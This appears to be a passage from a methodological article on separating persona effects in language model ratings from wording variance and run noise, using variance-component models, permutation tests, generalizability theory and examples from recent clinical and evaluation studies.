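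### Rewording compared with asking again

Schwager and colleagues read answer probabilities, so sampling noise did not affect their comparison. A researcher who samples answers has to check whether two answers to different wordings differ more often than two answers to the same wording.

Faghih and colleagues made this comparison with four models and three benchmarks. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording did. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within one wording, so rewording added 10.6 percentage points of disagreement to the noise.

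Measuring noise and wording variance at different temperatures can distort the comparison between them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured noise with ten random seeds and wording variance with 30 prompts, which combined three tones with ten persona wordings. It measured only the wording variance at temperature zero, so part of any gap between the two figures could come from the difference in temperature.

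The contrast can be larger when there is no single correct answer. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, to recommend products and services such as customer-management software (CRM). They measured the overlap between two recommendation lists as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of four brands with two in common have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The study used about 6,000 runs to measure repeats and another 6,000 to measure rewording:

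| Comparison | Average overlap of the lists |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Same prompt, the other company's model | 0.33 |
| Cosmetic rewording ("best CRM" to "top CRM") | 0.288 |
| Added constraint ("CRM" to "CRM for SaaS") | 0.135 |

Only cosmetic changes count as wording variance, because a buyer who adds a constraint is asking for something else. A cosmetic change altered the list about as much as switching from one company's model to the other's. If a nurse persona and an economist persona produced lists with an overlap of 0.3, that would not be enough to show a persona effect, even if repeats of the same prompt overlapped much more, because swapping "best" for "top" could have done the same. More reasoning effort changed the overlap between lists from reworded prompts by no more than 0.05 in either direction.

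Web search probably accounts for some of this, since a reworded query can bring up different pages. A model that rates policy proposals without searching may be steadier. The repeats and the rewordings also used different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.288. All four authors work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI systems present brands, and the paper criticises a common way of tracking brand visibility.

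### When is a paraphrase still the same persona?

Wording variance is informative only if the rewordings keep the same meaning, which is hard to guarantee. In the original description from the questionnaire study, Antonia sometimes puts off financial reviews. One supposedly equivalent version gives her "financial struggles" and "economic pressure", and says she values human connection above all else. A model could reasonably rate the Antonia in this version as more anxious and more sociable, and the questionnaire measures both traits.

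Schwager and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify that the rewordings are equivalent in meaning. They point out that the persona and item rewordings, whose equivalence is most open to dispute, moved the answers least in most cases, and they regard the instructions as equivalent almost by definition. But one instruction is to "respond in a way that matches your description", while another is only to say how much a statement applies to "you". Some of the effect of changing the instruction may therefore come from explicitly asking the model to use the persona.

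Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, explain why small additions to a prompt can matter. Directing attention to contradictions between two sentences sets a different task from neutrally asking how they relate, even though the sentences are the same. By this standard, "You are an economist who worries about public debt" is not a paraphrase of "You are an economist", because it draws attention to different consequences of a carbon tax.

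How much a persona's description may vary between versions depends on the claim being tested. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) represents each group of readers with several personas that differ in role, vocabulary and specific concerns but interpret a policy in the same way. This approach suits a claim about a group. A researcher studying economists in general could treat a labour economist and a trade economist as two versions of the same persona, but a researcher studying the effect of a particular description could not.

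*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice from a persona prompt about a person's language with advice produced in that language. Two variants of the persona prompt added that the person "grew up using" the language or "currently uses" it. The two kinds of advice differed in the same direction across versions on 14 of 17 linguistic measures, but the size of the difference depended on the version. Some of that change may reflect meaning rather than wording, since people can grow up with a language and stop using it.

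### Checking that paraphrases are equivalent

Automatic filters are the easiest way to check rewordings. Faghih and colleagues first discarded those that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, because near-copies barely test the effect of wording. They kept the rest only if two models both classified the meaning as the same and a third model then classified each version as implying the other. Testing both directions matters because "You are an economist who dislikes taxes" implies "You are an economist", but not the reverse.

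Filters that check whether a rewording keeps the original meaning may miss differences in connotation, such as between a "thrifty" and a "stingy" shopper. A strict filter can also remove the more unusual rewordings that people would really use, and so understate wording variance. The check is weaker if the same model writes and approves the rewordings, as in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), which used 50 versions of a shopper's statement. They include "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'm thinking about purchasing some trainers", which arguably express different degrees of intent in a study of purchase intent.

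Human raters can catch such differences, but they make mistakes too. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, human judgments matched the automatic verdict on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. If the mismatches were all faulty paraphrases and occurred independently, a question with seven rewordings would have a 13% to 19% chance of including at least one faulty paraphrase. The published figures don't measure how often two raters would agree with each other.

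Raters can check a paraphrased factual question by confirming that both versions have the same answer, but a persona description has no correct answer to compare. They could instead read each version without knowing which persona it belongs to and predict how that person would rate a few of the proposals. If versions of one persona lead to clearly different predictions, they are poor paraphrases, although raters may be relying on stereotypes.

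A blind audit stops researchers from choosing paraphrases by their results. Without one, a researcher who sees that a paraphrase moved the ratings may decide that it wasn't equivalent after all and drop it, which makes the persona effect look more robust. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two judges screened the rewrites, and a rewrite was excluded if either judge rejected it on any criterion. The tested models' answers played no part in the selection, although this can't correct an error that both judges share. On 262 matched prompts, the accepted rewrites caused no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices.

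## How can persona effects and noise be separated statistically?

Once a researcher has several accepted wordings of each persona, they can test whether the nurse and economist prompts differ by more than two wordings of the same persona do. To do this, they need to estimate how much each source of variation could have contributed to the 0.2-point gap.

### A model for one rating

Each rating in the policy example belongs to a persona p, a wording w of that persona, a proposal i and a run r. A simple model writes the rating as a sum:

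Y(p,w,i,r) = μ + P(p) + W(p,w) + I(i) + PI(p,i) + WI(p,w,i) + E(p,w,i,r)

| Term | Meaning | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall average rating | none (a constant) |
| P | How far the persona raises or lowers ratings in general | the effect under study |
| W | How far this wording of the persona shifts its ratings | 0.09 |
| I | How popular the proposal is with both personas | cancels out |
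| PI | The persona's particular liking for this proposal | 0.10 |
| WI | The wording's particular effect on this proposal | 0 |
| E | The luck of one run | 0.50 |

The variances are assumptions. A wording variance of 0.09 means that equivalent descriptions of a nurse typically shift the average up or down by 0.3 points. The run variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so these ratings are noisier than those in the earlier pairing example.

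W has two labels because each wording, such as "You work as a nurse", belongs to only one persona. Statisticians call such wordings nested within personas. The proposals are crossed with personas because both personas rate every proposal.

Suppose each persona has m wordings, every wording meets the same n proposals, and the researcher runs each prompt k times. Subtracting the economist average from the nurse average removes μ and I, which are the same for both. What remains is the true persona difference, P(nurse) − P(economist), plus the differences between the two personas' averages of W, PI, WI and E. If the terms are independent, averaging divides each variance by the number of separate draws in the average, and the subtraction adds the two personas' variances together:

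Var(gap) = 2 × [σ²(W)/m + σ²(PI)/n + σ²(WI)/(m·n) + σ²(E)/(m·n·k)]

The number of runs, k, appears only in the last term, so extra runs can't reduce the part that comes from wording.

### One gap, three values of z

Now take one wording per persona, 50 proposals and 20 runs, which makes 1,000 calls for each persona. Dividing the 0.2-point gap by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond about 2 in either direction corresponds to p < 0.05. The result depends on which terms the researcher puts into the standard error:

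| Sources of error counted | Variance of the gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.001 | 0.032 | 6.3 |
| Runs and proposals | 0.005 | 0.071 | 2.8 |
| Runs, proposals and wordings | 0.185 | 0.430 | 0.47 |

The choice depends on which factors are fixed and which are random. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a random factor as one whose levels are a sample of those the researcher might have used. A factor is fixed if the researcher cares only about the levels in the study. Persona is fixed here because the researcher chose nurses and economists on purpose. The proposals are random if the conclusion is meant to cover other proposals of the same kind, and the wordings are random if it is meant to cover other ways of describing a nurse.

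Each z in the table is correct for a different claim. The 6.3 is strong evidence that these two prompts produce different ratings of these 50 proposals. The 2.8, from the paired comparison over proposals, supports the claim that the same two prompts would also differ on similar proposals. Only the 0.47 applies to nurse and economist personas in general. It isn't evidence that they differ or that they are equivalent, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.0 points.

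It is a mistake to report 6.3 as evidence about the personas. All 1,000 nurse ratings come from prompts with the same sentence and share whatever shift it causes, so they are not independent evidence. The researcher has only one observation of each persona for comparing nurse prompts with economist prompts.

If wording effects follow a normal distribution and the two personas have no true difference, a test that accounts only for noise between runs would give p < 0.05 in about 89% of studies. With 100 runs instead of 20, that rises to about 95%. The paired test over proposals would give a false positive about 75% of the time.

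### Clark's argument about words

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this problem in the title of a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's central thought experiment, which he took from Coleman. Suppose people do equally well on nouns and verbs at some task, such as spelling. One experimenter tests many participants on a sample of nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. A second experimenter samples other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may well recur with new participants who see the same words, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general.

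In a persona study, the runs correspond to the participants in a spelling experiment, and the persona wordings correspond to the words they spell. Repeating a prompt adds runs without testing new wordings, like recruiting more people to spell the same ten nouns.

The resulting error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and examined the two usual tests, one averaging over words and the other over participants. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. Treating items as random is now well established in psycholinguistics, according to *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*.

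Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, with 500 random lists per condition. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. The usual margin of error for the first figure, about 4 points, accounts only for the choice of lists. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. They conclude that the usual formula gives only a lower bound on the margin of error. Testing whether GPT-4 can count therefore requires sampling questions and objects as well as lists.

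When an analysis leaves out a source of variation, it attributes that variance to another source. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies this idea to studies that collect a single answer per prompt, where noise between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. A persona study with one run and one wording can mistake both run noise and wording effects for persona effects.

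### Templates that every persona shares

So far each wording has belonged to one persona. A researcher can instead write sentence frames that fit any persona, such as "You are …", "Answer as … would" and "Imagine that you work as …", and put both "a nurse" and "an economist" into each. The frames are then crossed with personas, and the wording term splits in two:

W(p,t) = T(t) + PT(p,t)

T is the effect that template t has on every persona, and PT is the extra effect it has on a particular persona. If "Imagine that you work as …" raises all ratings by 0.2 points, the increase appears in both personas' averages and cancels out of the gap between them. The variance of the gap then contains σ²(PT)/m instead of σ²(W)/m.

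Judd and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments on faces. In one design, participants judge two computer-altered versions of each face, one closer to a typical White face and one closer to a typical Black face. Any oddity of a face affects both versions, so it cancels when the two judgments are compared. In another design, the faces belong to different real people, so the differences between individual faces stay in the error.

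How much the researcher gains depends on how the wording variance splits. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.09 comes from the template and 0.03 from the combination of template and persona. With ten shared templates, 50 proposals and two runs, the 0.2-point gap has a z of 1.9. With ten separate wordings for each persona, z would be 1.3, and with a single shared template, only 0.78.

The cancellation is partial because a template varies the frame but keeps the persona's description fixed. "A nurse", "a registered nurse" and "someone who works in nursing" describe the same persona, and none has an equally unusual counterpart for an economist. Variation in descriptions therefore remains nested within personas, and a study that varies only frames will miss it.

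A long-standing objection to Clark's correction is that it assumes experimenters draw their words at random and independently, when they usually match them. Schuurman (2011) summarises the reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful matching or counterbalancing greatly reduces the bias, so the ordinary test over participants is sufficient. A researcher who matches the nurse and economist prompts for length, tone and sentence frame gets some of this benefit. But while experimenters can match word lists on frequency and length in advance, nobody knows beforehand which features of a persona prompt will affect a given model's judgments. It is therefore safer to match the prompts and still estimate the remaining variance from wording.

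### Spending a fixed number of calls

The variance formula also shows how to divide a budget. The table returns to separate wordings for each persona and uses the variances assumed above:

| Wordings per persona | Proposals | Runs | Calls per persona | Standard error | z for a 0.2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.430 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.152 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 1.7 |
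| 36 | 50 | 1 | 1,800 | 0.098 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.072 | 2.8 |

Using the same 1,000 calls for new wordings instead of repeats nearly quadruples z. Repeats average out only the run noise, while new wordings average out both the run noise and the variation between wordings.

With one run per prompt and no wording-by-item variance, the best split of calls between wordings and proposals makes the two main error terms equal, σ²(W)/m = σ²(PI)/n. For 1,000 calls, that means about 30 wordings and 33 proposals. This gives a z of about 1.75 for this gap, so no split of 1,000 calls reaches 2. Using 20 wordings and 50 proposals gives nearly the same z, so the exact split matters little.

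If the true gap is 0.2 points, a design with an expected z of 2 will produce p < 0.05 only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at that threshold requires an expected z of about 2.8. That would take about 180 wordings per persona with 50 proposals, because the persona-by-item variance alone accounts for most of the permitted error, but only about 60 with 100 proposals.

Too few wordings limit a persona study in the same way that too few stimuli limit an experiment on people. Judd and colleagues give a formula for designs where each stimulus appears in only one condition. With a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and eight stimuli that account for 30% of the variance, it gives an expected t-statistic of at most about 1.3, however many participants take part. With 32 stimuli, the limit is about 2.6.

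If each combination of wording and proposal has only one rating, a researcher can't separate wording-by-item variance from run noise, because both appear as unexplained scatter. Testing the persona gap doesn't require separating them, but a researcher who wants to report the run noise can repeat a small subset of the prompts.

Adding wordings also takes more work than adding calls. Someone has to write each wording and check that it means the same as the others, and it may be hard to find 60 descriptions of a nurse that pass a blind audit. The study may therefore be unable to tell whether a gap as small as 0.2 points is a persona effect or noise.

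### Shuffling labels over wordings

The calculation above assumed that the researcher knew the wording variance. This variance can't be estimated from data with only one wording per persona, so the 0.47 would have to come from a pilot study or a guess. If each persona has several wordings, the researcher can use a permutation test, which doesn't require a variance formula.

The researcher averages all the ratings for each wording, over proposals and runs. Suppose three nurse wordings average 4.6, 4.3 and 4.0, and three economist wordings average 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8. The persona means are then 4.3 and 4.1, a gap of 0.2. If the persona made no difference, any three of the six averages could equally well have had the nurse label. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, and the researcher computes the gap for each. Ten of the 20 give a gap of at least 0.2 in either direction, so p = 10/20 =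 0.5.

The number of wordings limits how small p can get, because the observed arrangement and its mirror image always count:

| Wordings per persona | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

If each persona has only one wording, swapping the persona labels only changes the sign of the gap, so a permutation test isn't possible. With three wordings per persona, even a perfect separation between the personas can't produce a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or lower. That requires at least four wordings per persona, and five is a more comfortable start.

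Shuffling the labels of the individual ratings would be a different test. It would break up the groups of ratings that share a wording, and so repeat the error behind the z of 6.3. The p-value could be tiny because 2,000 ratings allow vastly more arrangements.

If the personas share templates, the researcher swaps the two persona labels within each template, which gives 2^m possible arrangements for m templates. Five templates give 32 arrangements and a smallest possible p of 0.06, while six give 64 and 0.03. Both versions of the test keep the set of proposals fixed, so a small p supports a claim about these 50 proposals and not about others.

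To cover wordings and proposals together, the researcher can fit the whole model at once. In the R package lme4, a common tool for such mixed models, the formula for nested wordings is

rating ~ persona + (1 | wording) + (1 | item) + (1 | persona:item) + (1 | wording:item)

The program estimates one variance for each bracketed term, and the leftover variance is run noise. Every wording needs its own label, such as nurse-1 and economist-1. If both personas have a wording labelled "1", the program will treat the two wordings as one shared template. Judd and colleagues report a related mistake in published analyses, where researchers specified a crossed design as nested and so ignored the variation between stimuli.

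The threshold for significance is also higher than 2 when there are few wordings. When wording accounts for most of the error, the threshold is about 2.1 with ten wordings per persona and 2.8 with three.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers call this way of planning a study generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s to find out how much a student's score depends on who marks the work, which tasks the test includes and when the student sits it. Each of these sources of variation is called a facet. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates a variance for each facet and interaction. The budget table was a small example of a design study, or D-study, which uses these estimates in a formula like the one above to project the error for designs that nobody has run yet.

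*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through both steps for language models that grade requests written by learners of English. The data are simulated, so the tutorial demonstrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real models. Three models grade 120 requests under four equivalent prompts, with five runs of each combination. A conventional reliability check across the five runs gives agreement between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

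The G-study is less flattering. Differences between the requests, which are what the grades should measure, have a variance of 1.089. The variances that change the order of the requests are 0.052 for prompts, 0.154 for models, 0.072 for prompts and models jointly, and 0.108 for runs and other unexplained error. The generalizability coefficient is the wanted variance divided by the wanted variance plus this error:

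1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

A D-study then projects the coefficient for other designs:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models improve reliability more than five runs of one prompt. The reliability coefficient also depends on whether the researcher's claim extends beyond the models tested. If the claim covers only the three models in the panel, the researcher can treat them as fixed, and the coefficient for the 4 × 3 × 1 design is 0.98 instead of 0.93.

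A high coefficient does not show that the grades measure the right thing. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all the simulated models, and the G-study counted it as part of the wanted variance. A persona study has the same problem. If every nurse wording contains the word "caring", the word's effect is part of P, not W, and adding more such wordings will not reveal it.

For a comparison of two personas, the standard error of the gap is usually more useful than a coefficient. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of models that judge other AI systems, gives a statistical reason. The coefficient includes the variance between the things being compared, which was estimated so poorly from a few dozen systems that its confidence interval exceeded 100% of its value. The smallest detectable difference leaves that variance out, and its interval was about ±7%. In the policy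 example, the smallest gap that would reach significance is 0.84 points with one wording and 20 runs, and 0.23 points with 20 wordings and one run.

### Total evaluation error in real data

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to real evaluations under the name "total evaluation error." Like the persona model above, Messing's model treats items and prompt wordings as random. It treats language models and temperatures as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose.

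In one test on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models assessed whether each of 141 responses was unsafe, using several judging prompts. Differences between the judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. The prompts hardly differed on average because a wording that made one judge stricter did not do the same to the others. A researcher using only one judge would have seen that 12.4% as an ordinary wording effect.

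The other test used MMLU, which needs no judge because it has an answer key. Differences between questions within a subject category contributed the most, at 72.2%, and differences between categories contributed 7.7%. The systems under test contributed 6.7%, and their particular strengths on particular questions contributed 10.5%. All the prompt terms together contributed 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

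The recommended design therefore differs between the two benchmarks. For AILuminate, three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost. For MMLU, it was best to use each call on a new question until the questions ran out, and then on a new prompt. Running each question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the design that followed the projections.

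Messing also shows that collecting more data under one configuration can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the average over all judges and prompts. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one configuration. Running one nurse prompt a thousand times would likewise narrow the interval around the result for that prompt.

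MLCommons, which releases the AILuminate benchmark, funded Messing's work on the paper. The findings are not especially favourable to the benchmark, since they imply that a score from one judge is unreliable.

### What a share is a share of

Messing's 2.7% for prompts on MMLU can't be compared directly with Schwager and colleagues' artifact shares of more than 50%. Messing divides the variance of an average score, while Schwager and colleagues divide only the part of the variation between single answers that their five components explain. Personality questionnaires may be far more sensitive to wording than knowledge tests, but these two percentages can't show it.

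The policy example shows how much the choice matters. Assume that differences in the proposals' popularity have a variance of 2. The wording variance is 0.09 and the run variance 0.50 in every row below:

| Variance that the researcher divides | Share for wording | Share for runs |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, including the proposals' popularity | 3% | 19% |
| One rating, without the proposals' popularity | 13% | 72% |
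| A persona's average in the gap, 10 wordings and 2 runs | 78% | 4% |
| A persona's average in the gap, 1 wording and 20 runs | 97% | 0.5% |

In the same data, wording could explain 3% of the variance between single judgments and 97% of the variance of the mean. The 3% figure would wrongly reassure a reader who is interested in a gap between personas. In Messing's AILuminate data, too, run noise was a large part of the variation between single judgments but less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

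Shares also depend on which levels the researcher includes. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. One faulty prompt can therefore greatly increase a model's apparent sensitivity to wording, and a set of near-identical prompts can reduce it to almost nothing.

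The range of things being compared matters too, as it does for the artifact share. Anand found that systems accounted for less of the variance in judges' scores when the comparison included only current frontier models, which are closer to one another in quality.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) analyses variation in the error of ratings rather than in the ratings themselves. The study had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. It defined error as the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, both on standardised scales. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in that error. The ratings themselves could still have depended heavily on the prompt. If a new prompt moves a rating from well above the pupils' result to equally far below it, the rating changes a great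 deal but the squared error stays the same.

Readers can compare studies more safely if each one reports its variance components in squared rating points, with the numbers of wordings, items and runs, because they can then compute whichever share they need. The components should come with intervals, as Kishore recommends, because a few wordings give only a rough estimate. In the simulated grading study, four prompts gave an estimated prompt variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore suggests six to ten vetted paraphrases for a more stable estimate.

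## Did the persona change the conclusion or something else?

If the gap between the nurse and economist prompts survives the tests for noise and wording, the persona probably caused it. But the persona may have changed something other than the conclusion. When a model discusses a carbon tax in prose, a persona can change at least five things:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Style | The nurse uses plainer words and mentions patients, but supports the tax as strongly as the economist |
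| Stated reasons | Both support the tax, the nurse for cleaner air and the economist because it puts a price on pollution |
| Timing | Both would adopt the tax, but the nurse wants a pilot study first |
| Compliance | The nurse's prompt says to put health before cost, and the rating follows that instruction |
| Conclusion | The nurse supports the tax and the economist opposes it |

Compliance is easy to mistake for a persona effect because the rating does change, but the same instruction might have changed it just as much without the word "nurse".

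### Scoring the conclusion apart from the prose

The simplest method is to have the model put its rating in a separate field and analyse only that field. If the task calls for prose, the researcher can define categories in advance and sort the answers into them.

In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 recommended a treatment for each of 100 real cancer cases as a surgical, a medical and a radiation oncologist. The prompts ruled out deferring to a further meeting, so every answer had to contain a recommendation. Two doctors sorted the answers into nine categories, such as surgery, drug treatment or further diagnostics, and agreed on 93.6% of the answers.

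Between 94% and 99% of the answers contained the language of the assigned specialty, yet all three personas recommended the same category in 72 of the 100 cases. Their agreement with the hospital's tumour board ranged from 78% to 84%, with no significant differences. This is weaker evidence that the personas reached the same conclusions, because two personas can agree with the board equally often and still differ on many cases, and the comparison had little statistical power. The other 28 cases are also hard to interpret, because each persona answered each case only once, so run-to-run noise could account for many of the disagreements.

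Measuring text similarity is a poor substitute for sorting the conclusions. In another condition, a single prompt had GPT-5 reason as all three specialists in turn. The role then explained 55% of the variance along the main dimension of a numerical representation of the texts, compared with 5% under separate prompts, but agreement with the tumour board was 82%, within the range of the separate personas.

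A second model can do the sorting, but it may be swayed by style, as *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) warns about judges of research ideas. Telling the judge to ignore style may not be enough. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) checks this by giving graders that instruction and having them mark both original answers and stylistically altered versions. A persona researcher could write the same conclusion in the nurse's style and in the economist's, and see whether the judge scores both alike. Hiding the persona's name from the judge also helps, although a phrase like "my patients" may still reveal the persona.

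Readers who compare answers by eye often see differences that aren't systematic. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, showed people two groups of ten short texts about a harvest, in which only the crops differed systematically. 54% of participants reported other differences. Their tool, Spotlight, searches for sets of words that are reliably more common under one prompt than another. In one test, it showed that a persona sometimes led the model to answer on behalf of the reader ("you believe") instead of giving its own opinion. A program that extracts only "true" or "false" would miss this.

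A persona can improve a model's labels without improving the reasons it gives, so the two should be scored separately. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and to list the words that justified each label. With Mistral-Medium, 11 of 21 personas brought the labels significantly closer to those of human annotators. No persona significantly improved the choice of words in any model, and some made it worse. The listed words may also not be the ones that led the model to its label.

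Style again varied separately from conclusions. When Mistral answered as a person without formal education, its reasoning scored 87 for reading ease, compared with 28 when it answered as a person with higher education (higher scores mean easier text). But personas that differed only in education largely agreed on the labels, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.57 for personas that differed in political views. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the lower score, because it would have reduced agreement among the education personas too. The political personas therefore probably changed Mistral's conclusions.

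### One set of cases under four chairs

Timing and compliance are harder to separate from the conclusion, because both affect the decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, recorded them separately in a simulated spine surgery department. Seven agents, each a language model with its own role, discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord.

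Five agents, including a radiologist and a neurologist, reported on each case once, and the program replayed their reports word for word in every run. The runs differed only in the prompts given to the chair, which made the decision, and to its deputy. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant. Since the reports were identical, differences between runs of the same case could come only from those prompts and the models' randomness.

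The chair chose between operating now, ordering more tests first, conservative care and postponement, or declared itself undecided. It also recorded whether surgery was indicated and whether any tests would lead to surgery. With three runs per case, each version of the chair made 60 rulings:

| Chair | Operate now | Surgery intended | Surgery judged indicated | Tests ordered per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
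| No persona | 57% | 100% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 90% | 4.0 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 98% | 0.7 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 53% | 5.1 |

The autocratic persona raised the share of immediate operations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 50), and the avoidant persona lowered it by 55 points (40 to 70). The consultative persona had no detectable effect.

The chair's persona appears to have a large effect on "operate now" but little effect on "surgery intended". Looking only at the first measure would suggest that the persona decides who has surgery. Bai and colleagues conclude that the personas mainly changed when to operate. The autocratic chair's results fit that conclusion well, but the chair without a persona already intended surgery in every run, so the autocratic persona could not have raised that figure.

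The avoidant persona changed more than timing, since the share of rulings in which the chair judged surgery indicated fell from 93% to 53%. The "surgery intended" category partly hides this drop because it also includes rulings where the chair expected its tests to lead to an operation.

### Following rules or expressing traits

These personas were rules of conduct, some of which nearly dictated the result. The avoidant chair's prompt told it to magnify risks and seek further evidence, "for example another dynamic MRI", so it was partly following instructions when it ordered tests first in 95% of runs. The autocratic chair's prompt suggested rejecting objections because conservative treatment would waste time, which is an argument for operating.

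The chairs did not follow every rule. The avoidant chair's prompt also included a rule to prefer the non-operative option, conservative care, but the chair chose it in only 2 of 60 runs.

To reduce the role of compliance, Bai and colleagues wrote a second version of each persona that described only character. The autocratic chair, for example, became someone whose self-esteem depends on being right. The descriptions could not contain words such as "surgery", "test", "family" or "delay". The autocratic chair now operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. The autocratic description therefore kept 57% of the effect of the rules (21 of 37 points), and the avoidant description kept 76% (42 of 55). Some behaviours carried over and others disappeared:

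| Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic chair leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic chair's plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair orders tests first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The behaviours that disappeared would all break a norm of clinical practice, and Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may suppress them. Alternatively, the behaviours may have appeared under the rules only because the rules named the actions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

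The 57% and 76% also don't show exactly how much of each effect was not compliance with an instruction, because a trait can imply an instruction. The avoidant description ends by saying that the chair tends to freeze when a situation demands a bold call. In a meeting about an operation, that comes close to an instruction to wait. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

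In the policy example, a researcher could similarly compare "You are a nurse" with "You are a nurse who puts health before cost". If only the longer prompt raises the ratings of health proposals, the model is probably following the added instruction.

### Why the runs agreed more often

Without a persona, all three runs gave the same ruling in 50% of cases. They agreed in 85% of cases with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant one. Some clinical systems treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability, and by that standard both personas made the department more reliable.

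But agreement rises automatically when one answer dominates. If a chair operates in 93% of runs whatever the case, three independent runs will all say "operate" with probability 0.93³, or about 80%. In general, if pₖ is the share of rulings in category k,

chance that three runs agree = Σ pₖ³

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing pairs of runs:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that agree, and C = Σ pₖ² is the share expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

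The autocratic chair gave the same ruling in all three runs for 17 of the 20 cases and split two to one on the other three. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of runs agrees, so A = (17 + 3 × 1/3)/20 = 0.90. Of the 60 rulings, 56 were to operate now and 4 were to test first, so C = (56/60)² + (4/60)² = 0.876. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.876)/(1 − 0.876), or about 0.20.

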